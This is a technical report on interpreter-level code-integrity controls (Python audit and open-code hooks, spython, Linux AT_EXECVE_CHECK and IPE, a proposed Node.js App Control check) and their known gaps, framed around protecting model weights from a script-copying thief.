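A hook can log an event and let the operation continue, raise an error to stop the operation, or end the process. If it raises an error, Python skips the remaining hooks. Dower designed hooks on the assumption that the program would then stop, and the documentation tells developers not to handle such errors. But a script's author can catch the error anyway and try something else. If the operation should never happen, it is safer for the hook to end the process.

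However, if an existing hook blocks a new one by raising a `RuntimeError`, Python hides the error and doesn't add the new hook. Whoever tried to add it could wrongly believe that it was working.

### How the open-code hook works

PEP 578 requires Python to use the function `io.open_code` to open a file it is about to import as a module or run as code. If a hook is set, Python passes the file's full path to the hook and reads the code from whatever the hook returns. Otherwise, `io.open_code` does much the same as Python's ordinary function for opening files.

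The hook can therefore read the whole file into memory, compare its hash with an allowlist and return that same copy. Python then runs the checked copy, even if someone replaces the file on disk after the check. WldpCanExecuteFile guards against the same swap in App Control. On Linux, the hook could also query the kernel about the file.

If the file isn't approved, the hook raises an error and Python doesn't load the file. Only native code can set the hook, and only once per process, so a script can't replace it with a more permissive one.

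Whether Python calls the hook depends on why it opens a file. It calls the hook when a program imports a module from a ZIP archive, because it treats the archive as code, but not when a program opens the same archive to list its contents, because it then treats the archive as data. Python's developers regard using the wrong function in their own code as a bug.

The hook doesn't cover compiled extension modules, which contain native code. In the forum thread *Locking down embedded interpreter for security*, Christian Heimes, the Python core developer who reviewed PEP 578, explained that Linux can load a native library only from a path, not from a file that is already open. The hook therefore can't supply a checked copy. Application control in the operating system can check these modules instead, since the system loads native libraries itself.

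### The events closest to PowerShell's controls

Five groups of events cover roughly what the PowerShell controls cover. The `ctypes` module in the table lets a Python script call functions in native libraries. A pickle is a file of saved Python objects that a program can restore later.

| Event | When Python raises it | What the hook receives | Closest PowerShell control |
|---|---|---|---|
| `compile` | Before compiling source code from a file or from text | The source and, if there is one, a file name | AMSI scans and script block logging |
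| `exec` | Before running compiled code on explicit request | The compiled code | The additional scan before Invoke-Expression runs text |
| `import` | Before looking for a module | The module's name and the places Python will search | Checks on modules |
| `ctypes.dlopen`, `ctypes.dlsym` and others | When a script loads a native library or finds or calls a function in it | The name of the library or function, or the details of the call | Constrained Language Mode's limits on calling Windows functions |
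| `pickle.find_class` | When a pickle refers to a function or class | The module and the name | Constrained Language Mode's limits on creating objects |

The comparison is loose because Constrained Language Mode blocks operations, while these events only report them. A hook that scans only text from the `compile` event would miss code given to Python as a syntax tree, which is code that a parser has already broken down into its parts. The `exec` event doesn't fire for ordinary function calls, since reporting them all would produce an unmanageable number of events.

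### A training script in three steps

This short script imports a module from disk, runs a line of code that is stored as text, and loads a pickle:

```
import pickle
import rates
exec("step = rates.base / 2")
with open("state.pkl", "rb") as f:
    state = pickle.load(f)
```

Suppose an organization has set an open-code hook that checks files against an allowlist, and an audit hook that receives every event.

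| Step | Does the open-code hook run? | Main audit events | Information the hooks receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import `rates` | Yes | `import`, `compile`, `exec` | The file's path, from which the hook can read all of its code |
| Run the text | No | `compile`, `exec` | The text, but not where it came from |
| Load `state.pkl` | No | `open`, `pickle.find_class` | The file's path and the name of each function or class it refers to |

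The import is the easy case because Python opens a file in order to execute it. Python raises the `import` event before it searches for the file, so the event can't identify the file, but the open-code hook receives the exact path. However, Python saves compiled copies of modules to start faster. If it loads the saved copy of `rates`, it doesn't compile the source again, and the open-code hook receives the path of the copy. The organization has to approve these copies too, or prevent Python from loading them.

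In the second step Python opens no file, so the open-code hook has nothing to check. Here the text is in the script, where a reviewer could have read it, but the script could just as easily build the text from a user's input or download it. An organization that checked only files would then approve the script and have no record of the code in the text. Like PowerShell's later AMSI scan, the `compile` event provides the text after the script has removed any obfuscation, so an audit hook can log it or send it to a scanner. An allowlist of hashes is less useful because generated code may be different each time.

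Python treats a pickle file as data, but the file can contain instructions to call functions while Python rebuilds the saved objects, so loading one from a stranger can amount to running the stranger's program. PyTorch's usual format for saved models builds on pickle. Dower left pickles out of the open-code hook, reasoning that code execution from a pickle is generally malicious and not something the programmer intended.

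The `pickle.find_class` event lets a hook refuse a class or function named in a pickle before Python uses it. A reference to one of the training program's own classes is normal, but a reference to a function that runs system commands is a strong warning sign. The event doesn't include the data that the pickle will pass to the function, although some functions raise their own events when called. A program can also replace the standard method for looking up these names, and Python then doesn't raise the event unless the programmer adds it.

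### What an administrator has to build

In *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython*, Dower and Heimes (2019) said that Python's audit hooks do nothing by default. Microsoft's script hosts contain the code that applies a policy, but an organization using Python has to write that code as well as the policy.

The main task is writing a custom program, usually in C, that sets the hooks and then starts Python. Whoever writes it has to decide how to recognize approved files, which events to block and where to send the log. The program can use the standard Python library unmodified, which makes updates easier. The organization must keep ordinary Python off the machine, because users could run it to avoid the hooks. Dower suggests giving developers a less restrictive version of the program, since attackers also target their machines.

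The custom program must also handle code that doesn't come from a file, since a user can normally type Python code on the command line or send it from another program. Python raises an event in each case, so an audit hook can stop Python from starting. Environment variables can affect which modules Python loads, so Dower and Heimes recommend ignoring them. They also recommend strict permissions on temporary and personal folders.

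Dower wants administrators to log nearly everything and block very little. Blocking one method may push an attacker toward another that is harder to detect. A full log lets investigators reconstruct an attack afterward. Administrators should send the logs off the machine quickly, before an attacker can delete them. If a hook does block something, it should write the log entry first, so that administrators can find out why the process disappeared.

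A full log can also reveal attempts to avoid logging. Importing a module from source normally produces an `import` event and then a `compile` event. If the `compile` event is missing, someone may have interfered with the process. This check works only if Python can't use saved compiled copies, because loading them doesn't produce a `compile` event either.

This preference for detection suits a company that can clean up after an intrusion. It is less suited to protecting model weights, because a thief who has copied them off the network keeps them even if the log later shows how the theft happened.

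### The spython examples

To show what such a program might look like, Dower wrote an example named spython. Official Python releases don't include it. PEP 551 describes these restrictions:

| Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|
| The first argument must be a script file, with no options before it | Users can't supply code on the command line or use an option to load a pickle |
| Python ignores its environment variables and the user's personal package folder | Users have fewer ways to change which modules Python loads |
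| Code files must end in `.py` | Python can't use saved compiled copies |
| The audit hook refuses new hooks | Scripts can't add hooks of their own |
| The audit hook blocks `pickle.find_class` | Pickles can't refer to functions or classes in the standard way |
| The audit hook blocks `os.system` | Scripts can't use this function to run system commands |

Under these restrictions, the training script's import would work if the organization approved `rates.py`, and the line of text would run and appear in the log. But `state.pkl` would load only if it contained basic data such as numbers and text. If the script had saved objects of its own classes, the organization would need a list of permitted names instead of a complete ban.

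Spython blocks `os.system` but allows `subprocess.Popen`, so scripts can still start other programs. Dower made this compromise because `subprocess.Popen` has many legitimate uses. An attacker who has found a flaw in a running program can also make it call `os.system` more easily than `subprocess.Popen`, because `os.system` needs only a single string.

Some features of the example are for demonstration only. It writes its log to a local file and takes the file's location from an environment variable. Dower advises against both on production machines. The example also has an interactive mode that a restricted version should leave out.

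By 2019 there were separate examples for Windows and Linux. The Windows example sends events to the Windows event log. Python files can't carry a signature, so the example checks them against a catalog, a separate signed file that lists their hashes. The check uses WinVerifyTrust, which Windows also uses for PowerShell scripts. Standard Python installers for Windows include a catalog for Python's own non-binary files.

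The Linux version stores each file's hash in an extended attribute, a label that the file system keeps alongside the file. In one demonstration, spython did not start because the hash of a standard Python module didn't match the stored one. After an administrator ran a tool that recorded the correct hashes, spython started normally. The Linux version also rejects code from any file system on which the administrator has forbidden execution.

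Dower and Heimes presented the Linux version as a proof of concept and listed its weaknesses. Ordinary file permissions protect the labels, so someone who can change a file may also be able to change its hash. Signing the hashes or using a more restricted kind of attribute would prevent this. The standard format for container images also lost the labels at the time, which would be a serious drawback for organizations that run software in containers.

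### Remote debugging and other recent changes

Python 3.14 added `sys.remote_exec`, which makes another Python process on the same machine run a script. Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic (2024) proposed it in *PEP 768* so that developers could debug a live service without stopping it. Older tools forced code into the process at arbitrary moments, which could crash the process. With `sys.remote_exec`, the target process's interpreter runs the script when it next reaches a safe point.

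PowerShell disables its similar command, Enter-PSHostProcess, on locked-down machines. Python leaves remote debugging on by default and relies on the operating system to restrict it. Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* explains that attaching requires the same privileges as using a native debugger, and that an attacker with those privileges could inject code anyway. The argument is fair, but the required privileges vary between machines. Galindo Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that some Linux distributions let any process attach to another owned by the same user. On such a machine, an unapproved script could run inside an approved program.

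An audit hook can prevent this. Before running the script, Python raises an event in the target process that includes the script's path. It also raises an event in the process that made the request. Python documents three ways to turn the feature off: an environment variable, a command-line option and a build option. The build option suits a program like spython best because it applies however someone starts the interpreter. None of the three affects native debuggers.

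The latest version, Python 3.15, came out on October 9, 2026. Its release notes list no built-in policy for the hooks, but some changes affect how organizations might use them. One concerns .pth files, which add folders to the places where Python looks for modules. These files can also contain code that Python runs at startup, and it is hard to tell in advance what that code will do. Version 3.15 introduces .start files, which name a specific function to run instead. For now, Python still runs code in .pth files.

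Version 3.15 also lets programs delay loading a module until they first use it, which delays the check on the module's file too. An unapproved module might not cause an error until a training job had been running for hours, and a short trial run might never load it. The new version also includes a profiler, a tool for finding slow code, that can attach to running processes. An organization that wants to use the profiler in production may have to allow some access it would otherwise block.

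### What the hooks cost

Dower measured how adding the events affected Python's speed when no hooks were attached. The vast majority of benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before. Since the differences went in both directions, much of the variation was probably measurement noise. The figures date from before Python 3.8, and nobody appears to have published a later measurement.

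They also don't show how much an active hook slows a program. Dower left that out because organizations choose whether to use one. Dower and Heimes describe hooks written in C as faster and those written in Python as slow, but give no numbers. The slowdown probably depends on the program. A data-loading job that opens millions of small files would call the hook for each file, while a long calculation in native code might hardly call it at all.

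### The limits that the developers concede

Dower and Heimes wrote that the hooks provide "transparency, not security". One reason is that Python raises events only where its developers have added them. Victor Stinner, another core developer, compared this to whack-a-mole (vstinner, 2021). The events cover only known dangers, so an attacker can exploit any operation the developers forgot. Stinner didn't consider this a flaw, but wanted it documented. Heimes (2021) agreed, and added that hooks may not run very late in the interpreter's shutdown. *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) added the warning against using the hooks as a sandbox, an environment meant to contain untrusted code. Earlier attempts to build a sandbox inside Python had all failed.

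Native code is a larger gap. An extension module written in C can open a file or a network connection by calling the operating system directly, and Python raises no event unless the module's developers added one. Machine learning libraries such as PyTorch do much of their work in native code. If the weight-copying script used a native library to copy the file, the hook might receive an event when the library loaded but none for the copy. Native code can also alter the interpreter's memory, including the hooks, much as attackers tamper with AMSI. The documentation therefore recommends removing or closely monitoring modules like `ctypes` that give scripts access to arbitrary memory.

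The hooks also come without a threat model, an account of which attacks they should stop and who might carry them out. When a developer asked for one before PEP 578 was adopted, Dower (2019) replied in the mailing-list thread *PEP 578* that Python's users are too diverse for its developers to predict their threats. Each organization has to design its own threat model. An organization that worries mainly about malicious packages might concentrate on imports and pickles, while one that worries about a stolen employee account would also have to restrict how people start Python and which files they can read.

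## How do Linux and Node.js let an interpreter ask for permission?

Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added a way for an interpreter to check whether the kernel would allow a file to be executed. Python's open-code hook would be a natural place to make this check. But no released version of Python, Bash or any other widely used interpreter appears to make it, and the kernel can't force interpreters to do so. A similar feature for Node.js on Windows is still a proposal.

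### Two ways to run the same script

A Linux user can run a script directly, by typing its path, or pass it to an interpreter. Suppose the weight-copying script from earlier sections is saved as `copy.py` in a user's personal folder. The administrator has mounted that part of the disk with the "noexec" option, which forbids running programs from it.

| Command | How the kernel treats the script | Result |
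|---|---|---|
| `./copy.py` | As a file to execute | The kernel refuses |
| `python copy.py` | As a file to read | Python runs the script |

For the first command, the kernel checks the file's execute permission, the noexec option and the rules of any security module the administrator has turned on, such as SELinux. For the second, it makes those checks only on the Python interpreter. Linux already had several systems for restricting execution, but none of them covered scripts passed to an interpreter, according to slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference.

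### From O_MAYEXEC to AT_EXECVE_CHECK

The idea comes from CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux developed by France's national cybersecurity agency. Its interpreters opened scripts with a flag, O_MAYEXEC, to signal that they might execute the contents. CLIP OS used this approach for more than a decade, with modified versions of Bash, Perl, Python and Java, according to kernel developer Mickaël Salaün's *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* (2024). The approach worked because one organization controlled the kernel and every interpreter.

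ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, has a similar restriction. It modifies the standard C library so that programs can't load shared libraries from a noexec location. But the library does this check without involving the kernel, so the kernel doesn't log it or apply its other rules.

Salaün proposed O_MAYEXEC for standard Linux in December 2018. Other kernel developers thought a flag for opening files wasn't flexible enough, and later versions used other names and mechanisms, including a separate system call (a request that programs make to the kernel). Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wanted the feature to follow the kernel's existing rules for executing files. Version 23, posted in December 2024, did this by adding a flag called AT_EXECVE_CHECK to execveat, an existing system call for starting programs.

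### What the check covers

With this flag, execveat runs the kernel's usual permission checks on a file without executing it. It returns zero if the kernel would allow execution, and otherwise the same error a real attempt would return. The check ignores the file's format, so it also works for a Python module that nobody would run directly.

Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, asked why interpreters couldn't use an older call that reports whether a file has execute permission. In the discussion of *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, 2025), Salaün replied that the older call checks only file permissions and mount options. An interpreter that relied on it could run a script that SELinux would have stopped.

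`python copy.py` is meant to succeed or fail exactly as `./copy.py` does. The same should apply to `python < copy.py`, which connects the file to Python's input, because Python can still identify the open file and have the kernel check it. If another program reads the file and pipes the text to Python, there is no reliable way to tell where the text came from. Salaün says a secure system should be able to forbid such piped input, along with commands typed at Python's prompt.

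The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* recommends that an interpreter check every file it treats as code. For Python, that includes imported modules as well as the main script. Python packages usually install modules without execute permission, because nobody runs them directly. An organization would therefore have to add execute permission to many files before enforcing the check.

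Some kernel developers still doubt the design. Andy Lutomirski objected that the interpreter doesn't specify what kind of code it expects when it calls the kernel. A file that is harmless as Python might do something else if Bash ran it, but the kernel would return the same result to both interpreters. Salaün replied that the flag only checks whether the kernel would execute the file. Ts'o asked for a single document describing the attacks the feature should stop.

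### Two settings that tell the interpreter what to do

Many scripts run today without execute permission, so an interpreter that always enforced the check would break existing systems. Linux therefore separates the check from the decision to act on it. Each process has two settings, SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE and SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE, which determine what an interpreter running in that process should do.

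| RESTRICT_FILE | DENY_INTERACTIVE | What the interpreter should do | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run all scripts and typed commands | Systems that trust everyone, or that are preparing for restrictions |
| On | Off | Run only scripts that pass the check, but accept typed commands | Sessions for trusted users who might run a malicious script by mistake |
| Off | On | Run all scripts, but refuse typed commands | Services without interactive users, where something else verifies the scripts but execute permissions may not be ready |
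| On | On | Run only scripts that pass the check, and refuse typed commands | System services that should run only trusted scripts, even for untrusted users |

If Python followed these settings, it would run `copy.py` in the first and third cases and refuse it in the others. But in the second case, the user could still open the script in a text editor and paste its lines at the Python prompt. Only the last case would stop both the script and the pasted lines, but it would also stop researchers from using Python interactively, which many of them do all day.

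PowerShell avoids this choice by running typed commands in Constrained Language Mode. Linux has no equivalent of App Control's "require sandbox" result, so an interpreter can only run the code or refuse it. Neither setting covers text that an approved script turns into code while it runs.

With both settings off, interpreters should still make the check but ignore the result. The kernel can then log scripts that would have failed, much as audit mode does on Windows, so administrators can correct the scripts' permissions before turning on enforcement.

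A program that sets up a user session, a service or a container (an application packaged with the files it needs) can turn the settings on before it starts anything else. It doesn't need administrator rights to do this, and every process it starts inherits the settings (Salaün, 2024, *security*). Each setting has a lock, which the documentation recommends using everywhere except in test environments. Interpreters shouldn't offer an option or environment variable that turns the checks off, because an untrusted user could use it.

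Organizations that build an interpreter for one tightly controlled system can make it behave as though both settings were always on, as long as they ensure that all legitimate files pass the check.

### The gap between checking and reading

According to the documentation, interpreters should open a script first and then check the open file, not its path. Otherwise, someone could replace the file after the kernel approved the path, and the interpreter would open the replacement. App Control's newer function avoids this problem in the same way.

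On Linux, even if the interpreter checks and reads the same open file, another process may be able to change its contents between the check and the read. When a user runs a program directly, the kernel prevents other processes from writing to its file while it runs, but it doesn't protect a script passed to an interpreter in this way.

An interpreter that reads the file before checking it is still vulnerable, because an attacker could let it read a malicious version and then restore the approved one before the check. Python's open-code hook can avoid this if it hashes the same copy that Python will run, but AT_EXECVE_CHECK checks the file on disk.

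In August 2025 Salaün proposed a flag called O_DENY_WRITE to close the gap. The interpreter would open the script with this flag, and the kernel would block changes to the script while the interpreter checked and then read it. Christian Brauner, who maintains the part of the kernel that handles files, rejected the idea within days because the flag would let programs make arbitrary files unwritable, which could break other software. Brauner wanted the work done in the interpreters instead. Salaün soon described the flag as "now abandoned", and the Linux kernel documentation for version 7.2 doesn't mention it.

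Aleksa Sarai of the Linux company SUSE suggested that interpreters could map the script into memory privately instead of reading it. Lutomirski tried this and found that later changes to the file still appeared in the mapped copy. Another developer got the same result with a test in C. That developer's earlier test had seemed to show the opposite because, as Jann Horn pointed out, Python hadn't yet written the change to the file.

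The gap matters when a policy approves particular contents on a writable file system. If a policy approves everything on a particular disk, a script on that disk is still approved after someone edits it, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting until after the check to make the edit. If the disk is read-only, nobody can edit the script.

Containers can create this situation because many use OverlayFS, which places a writable layer over a read-only one. When a program changes a file in the lower layer, OverlayFS copies it to the upper layer and changes the copy. In January 2026, Fan Wu reported in *ipe* that, in a test, the kernel approved a script in a verified lower layer, but the interpreter then read a changed version from the unverified upper layer.

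Wu proposed adding a warning to the documentation, with advice to make the upper layer read-only. Amir Goldstein, who works on OverlayFS, called this impractical for 90% of the container users who chose OverlayFS because it lets them write. He regarded the race as a general weakness of the check on writable file systems and thought that interpreters should read the file and then confirm that it hadn't changed. The Linux 7.2 documentation doesn't include Wu's warning.

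### Where the kernel gets its answer

How useful the check is depends on the rules behind it. On a typical Linux machine, users can give execute permission to their own files. If Python made the check there, the thief in the example could mark `copy.py` as executable and run it as before.

Mounting users' folders with noexec is the simplest improvement. It works like an AppLocker path rule, and also depends on stopping users from writing to approved locations. Salaün describes a policy of this kind as "write xor execute", meaning that a user may write to a location or execute files from it, but not both.

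Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), which Linux has included since version 6.12, is closer to App Control. It approves files based on properties that can't change while the system is running. One such property is the root hash used by dm-verity, a kernel feature that protects a whole read-only volume. The root hash is a single value computed from the volume's contents, so if any file changed, the contents would no longer match it. Another feature, fs-verity, does this for individual files.

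An IPE policy might allow every volume whose root hash has a valid signature and refuse everything else. IPE applies its rules from top to bottom, so an administrator who discovers a bad volume can add a rule at the top that denies its root hash. Old signed scripts are therefore easier to block than on Windows. If a company distributes its Python code as one signed volume per release, a single rule can withdraw a whole release, including scripts whose flaws nobody has listed.

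IPE also protects its own policy. An administrator has to sign it, and each update must have a higher version number than the policy it replaces, so an attacker can't restore an older, weaker one. In permissive mode, IPE logs violations without blocking anything.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends IPE for machines with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, whose owner builds all the software, and says it is "a long-way off" from general-purpose use. Linux distributions sign most of their packages but usually not the files inside them, so IPE has nothing to verify after installation. IPE also can't verify code that programs generate in memory, and it can't protect against a malicious developer who is authorized to sign.

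IPE checks compiled programs and libraries automatically. For scripts, it depends on the interpreter to use AT_EXECVE_CHECK. If Python doesn't, IPE will verify the Python interpreter but not the Python code it runs.

The older Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can appraise a file, which means comparing its hash with an approved value and denying access if they differ. It can also measure a file, which only adds the hash to a list that another computer can inspect to decide whether to trust the machine. The code merged for Linux 6.14, described in *AT_EXECVE_CHECK introduction for v6.14-rc1*, included a change by Mimi Zohar that connected IMA to the new check.

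IMA measurement normally reports a violation if one process opens a file for writing while another is using it. It didn't report one when a process executed a file that was already open for writing, because the kernel was supposed to prevent that. AT_EXECVE_CHECK sends scripts through the same part of IMA, but the kernel doesn't block writes to scripts. IMA's measurement list could therefore record an approved script when the interpreter had read something else. Roberto Sassu, an IMA developer, pointed this out during the O_DENY_WRITE discussion and proposed adding the missing test.

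### Azure Linux with OS Guard

Microsoft helped develop IPE and first used it on its own cloud infrastructure. In 2025 it announced Azure Linux with OS Guard, a version of Linux for customers to use on machines that run containers. Weston and Huruli (2025) explained in *Azure Linux with OS Guard* that the system folder containing most programs is a read-only volume protected by dm-verity. IPE allows only programs from trusted, signed volumes to run, including programs inside containers.

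The trial version that Microsoft released in August 2025 enforced IPE. OS Guard became available that November on Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's service for running containers. Microsoft (2025) said code integrity would run in audit mode during the preview so that customers could test their policies.

OS Guard is still a preview and still runs IPE in audit mode, which records that untrusted code ran but doesn't block it. Microsoft's overview nevertheless lists preventing untrusted code from running as one of OS Guard's benefits.

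Microsoft has also chosen a replacement, Azure Container Linux, which is ready for production and supports machines with NVIDIA GPUs. It has the read-only system folder and enforces SELinux rules by default, but it doesn't include IPE. Microsoft plans to add IPE in a future release and then retire OS Guard. Neither product therefore offers enforced code integrity as a standard feature on Azure Kubernetes Service yet.

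### Which interpreters make the call?

Modified and experimental interpreters have shown that the approach can work. CLIP OS modified the interpreters for several languages to use the older O_MAYEXEC flag. For AT_EXECVE_CHECK, the kernel's source code includes a sample interpreter called "inc", with 28 tests, that shows developers how to make the check and follow the two settings. There is also a proof of concept for spython, Dower's example of a restricted Python.

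| Interpreter | Does a released version appear to use AT_EXECVE_CHECK? | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| CPython, the standard version of Python | No | A proof of concept for spython, written for an earlier version of the kernel proposal |
| Bash | No | Modified versions in CLIP OS, using O_MAYEXEC |
| Perl | No | A modified version in CLIP OS, using O_MAYEXEC |
| Node.js | No | An open discussion of the changes it would need |

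It is hard to prove that no interpreter makes the call, because a company could have added it to a private version. But according to the kernel's documentation, existing interpreters won't work with IPE until someone adds the call. Weston and Huruli wrote in August 2025 that Microsoft was contributing "kernel changes for interpreter enlightenment", with Bash and Python as examples. Those are changes to Linux, and the interpreters need changes too. *Script execution control*, from the Linux distribution openEuler, adapts an earlier version of the check for openEuler's 6.6 kernel. It includes IMA support but no interpreters.

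The slow adoption is understandable. Until 2025 the kernel had no final feature for interpreters to use. Most machines have no policy that would make the check worthwhile, and administrators have little reason to write one while interpreters ignore it. On Windows, Microsoft could change PowerShell and the operating system together.

Partial adoption would also leave a gap. Dower (2024), in *exec*, pointed out that an interpreter that doesn't enforce the check is a trivial way around it. If Python refused `copy.py` but the machine had an ordinary version of Perl, the thief could rewrite the script in Perl. As on Windows, an administrator would have to remove or block every interpreter that doesn't enforce the check.

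An organization that needs the check now could add it to the open-code hook in its own custom Python program.

### Node.js on Windows

A Node.js contributor took up the same problem on Windows in August 2024, proposing in pull request 54364, *src*, that Node.js check JavaScript files against App Control (rdw-msft, 2024). (A pull request is a set of changes that a project's members review before accepting.) Node.js had recently removed its own experimental policy system, and the contributor saw this as a chance to use the operating system's policy instead.

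The main benefit of a code check would be to stop a bug that lets an attacker write files from also letting them run code. Suppose a bug in a web application lets an attacker save a file anywhere on the server. The attacker could overwrite one of the application's scripts and wait for Node.js to run it. The check would make Node.js refuse to load the changed script, because it would no longer match its approved hash.

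The proposal's two settings closely resemble the two on Linux. EnforceCodeIntegrity makes Node.js call WldpCanExecuteFile before it loads a module. DisableInteractiveMode turns off the interactive prompt and the command-line options that run text as code. Both are off by default. An administrator sets them in the App Control policy, so someone who can only start Node.js can't change them.

The proposal relies on signed catalogs, as the Windows version of spython does. The application's developer would list the hashes of all its files in a catalog and sign the catalog. The hashes have to come from the final files, because many developers compress their code just before release, which changes the hashes. Node.js would submit each file to Windows after opening it, as Microsoft recommends.

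The proposed Node.js documentation, *Code Integrity*, describes the feature as "an additional safety belt, not a strict security boundary". Node.js treats all the code it runs as trusted, so its developers might not consider a bypass of the check a vulnerability. The documentation also tells application developers to avoid `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code, and to load modules only by the standard methods. One reviewer asked whether the proposal blocked `eval` and how it handled two other features that can run text. In the proposed code, the restriction applies to text supplied on the command line, so an approved script could still call `eval`.

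One of the project's reviewers tried the feature on a Windows machine, found the App Control policy hard to set up for Node.js, and asked for a step-by-step guide. Most administrators will need one too, since they know the project less well than the reviewer does.

The pull request was still open in April 2026. It would add a page called "Code integrity" to the official documentation, but the published contents list for Node.js 26.3.0 has no such page. Node.js's support for App Control therefore exists only as proposed code. If an administrator allows the official version of Node.js, App Control doesn't check the scripts that Node.js runs.

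According to the proposed documentation, plans for Linux will follow once the kernel has the necessary features. Linux 6.14 added them. In *Script execution control on Linux*, Salaün (l0kod on GitHub) had already written that Node.js would have to check every file that contains code and follow the two kernel settings. That request is also still open.

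## Could Python have a constrained mode of its own?

Python's open-code hook and the Linux executability check can only accept or refuse a file, with no middle option like PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode. Standard Python almost certainly can't have an equivalent. Developers have tried several times to restrict code from inside the interpreter, and each attempt failed. Some short scripts could run in a smaller language that resembles Python, but machine learning code could not.

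### Why sandboxes inside Python fail

A sandbox inside Python has to keep dangerous functions away from untrusted code, but the interpreter and its libraries need the same functions for normal operation. PEP 578 gives the example of compiling text into bytecode, the instructions that the interpreter executes. Untrusted code shouldn't have this ability, because it could create code that nobody has checked, but Python also compiles text whenever it imports a module from source. Removing the ability completely would break these imports, while leaving any of it in place gives untrusted code too many indirect ways to reach it.

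Python once had a restricted mode. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes two modules, rexec and Bastion, that let a trusted program run untrusted code in a "padded cell". The trusted program supplied its own versions of functions such as `open`, and Bastion limited access to particular objects. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used this system to run small programs from web pages. According to Python's *rexec*, untrusted code could by default import only 18 of the built-in modules, but it could read any file.

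Python's developers disabled both modules in version 2.3 because a redesign of Python's classes had given scripts new ways to inspect objects, and the restrictions didn't cover them. In *new features for 2.3?*, Guido van Rossum, who created Python, quoted a message that attributed most of the holes in rexec to this change. He still wanted a restricted mode and hoped it would work again one day. Python 3 removed rexec.

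In 2009 a developer known as Tav tried to revive the idea with a six-line change to the interpreter. In the discussion that van Rossum (2009) started, Benjamin Peterson asked whether Python's developers wanted to maintain such guards as the language changed, since new features would surely create new ways around them. That was how rexec had failed. Van Rossum was more willing to let Tav experiment, because Tav's code would run on Google's App Engine, which had its own sandbox around the whole process.

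Victor Stinner then spent three years on a similar project, pysandbox, and abandoned it because a single bug anywhere in the interpreter could defeat the sandbox. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) reports that two of the interpreter's source folders contained more than 126,000 lines of C code. A few weeks earlier, participants in a security contest had found two ways around pysandbox's restrictions in less than a day.

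The repairs also made pysandbox less useful, because each one removed part of the language. Eventually, scripts couldn't even delete an entry from a Python dictionary. Stinner decided that pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`, and recommended putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox. In a reply, Coghlan (2013) agreed that only isolation by the platform deserved even limited trust, and added that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure within a process.

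### Why restrictions suit PowerShell better

In PowerShell, approved compiled commands carry out most tasks, and scripts mainly connect them. Microsoft could therefore remove much of the language's power and still leave administrators with a working shell. Python scripts, by contrast, work directly with the functions and objects in their libraries.

| | PowerShell | Python |
|---|---|---|
| What does the work | Commands that keep their access to the system when the script is constrained | Libraries that the script calls directly |
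| What a typical script needs | Commands, variables, loops and a few basic types | Imported modules and the many types they define, often with classes of its own |
| Boundary between approved and unapproved code | Separate language modes, with rules about which functions a module exports | None, so a script can inspect and replace parts of the modules it imports |
| Creating new code | PowerShell can block it without disabling ordinary commands | Importing a module from source depends on it |
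| Native code | Constrained scripts reach it through approved commands | Machine learning scripts use native extension modules throughout |

PowerShell has an imperfect but specific boundary that Microsoft can repair. Python's developers would first have to create one, then change many existing libraries to work within it.

This short PyTorch script defines a model that doubles numbers, compiles it and runs it:

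```
import torch

class Double(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return 2 * x

model = torch.compile(Double())
print(model(torch.ones(3)))
```

Suppose Python applied PowerShell's rules to an unapproved copy of this script. The import could succeed if an administrator had approved PyTorch. The class definition would fail because Constrained Language Mode doesn't let scripts define classes, and `torch.compile` would fail because it creates new code. Almost every program that trains a model contains a similar class definition, so these rules would stop ordinary work as well as attacks.

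An administrator could loosen the rules by approving everything in PyTorch. But PyTorch includes functions for loading and saving weights, since training scripts need them. An unapproved script could then use those functions to copy the weights without calling Python's file-copying function. It could also use PyTorch to compile new code, which Constrained Language Mode is meant to prevent.

### How machine learning code creates new code

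`torch.compile` speeds up a model by replacing parts of it with newly generated code. Its front end, TorchDynamo, reads a Python function's bytecode and extracts the mathematical operations as a graph (Red Hat, 2025). When TorchDynamo reaches an operation it can't handle, it ends the graph, lets that operation run and starts another graph.

The back end, TorchInductor, turns the graphs into code. For GPUs it often uses Triton, a language and compiler for small GPU programs called kernels, which are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* (Ulgen, 2024) says that TorchInductor generates Triton kernels and times them to find the fastest. The resulting code can depend on the model, the shape of the data, the software versions and the GPU, so an administrator would find it very hard to list its hashes in advance.

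PyTorch saves the compiled results to avoid recompiling, by default in a folder such as `/tmp/torchinductor_myusername`. Triton by itself uses a folder in the user's home directory, but PyTorch normally moves Triton's files to the temporary folder as well, as Ulgen and Larsen explain in *Compile Time Caching Configuration*. A cautious administrator would forbid execution in both places, because users can write to them.

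There can also be too many files to review. In a forum post, *What is accumulating in /tmp/torchinductor_{USER}/triton?*, a user reported hundreds of gigabytes in Triton's folder after their training run ran out of disk space and crashed.

Mounting the folder with Linux's noexec option would affect the three main kinds of generated file differently:

| Generated file | Effect of noexec |
|---|---|
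| Shared libraries that connect Triton to the GPU driver | Linux refuses to load them, so Triton can't run its kernels |
| Python source files | Python can still read and run them |
| GPU kernels | The driver can still send them to the GPU, because the main processor doesn't execute them |

The option would therefore break Triton while leaving much of the generated code unchecked. Triton creates the shared libraries by calling a C compiler while a program is running, as the proposed change *_build* (SomeoneSerge, 2024) shows. Elasticsearch, a search engine, has the same difficulty with noexec. It unpacks a native library into a temporary folder when it starts, and Elastic's *JNA temporary directory not mounted with noexec* tells administrators to allow execution there.

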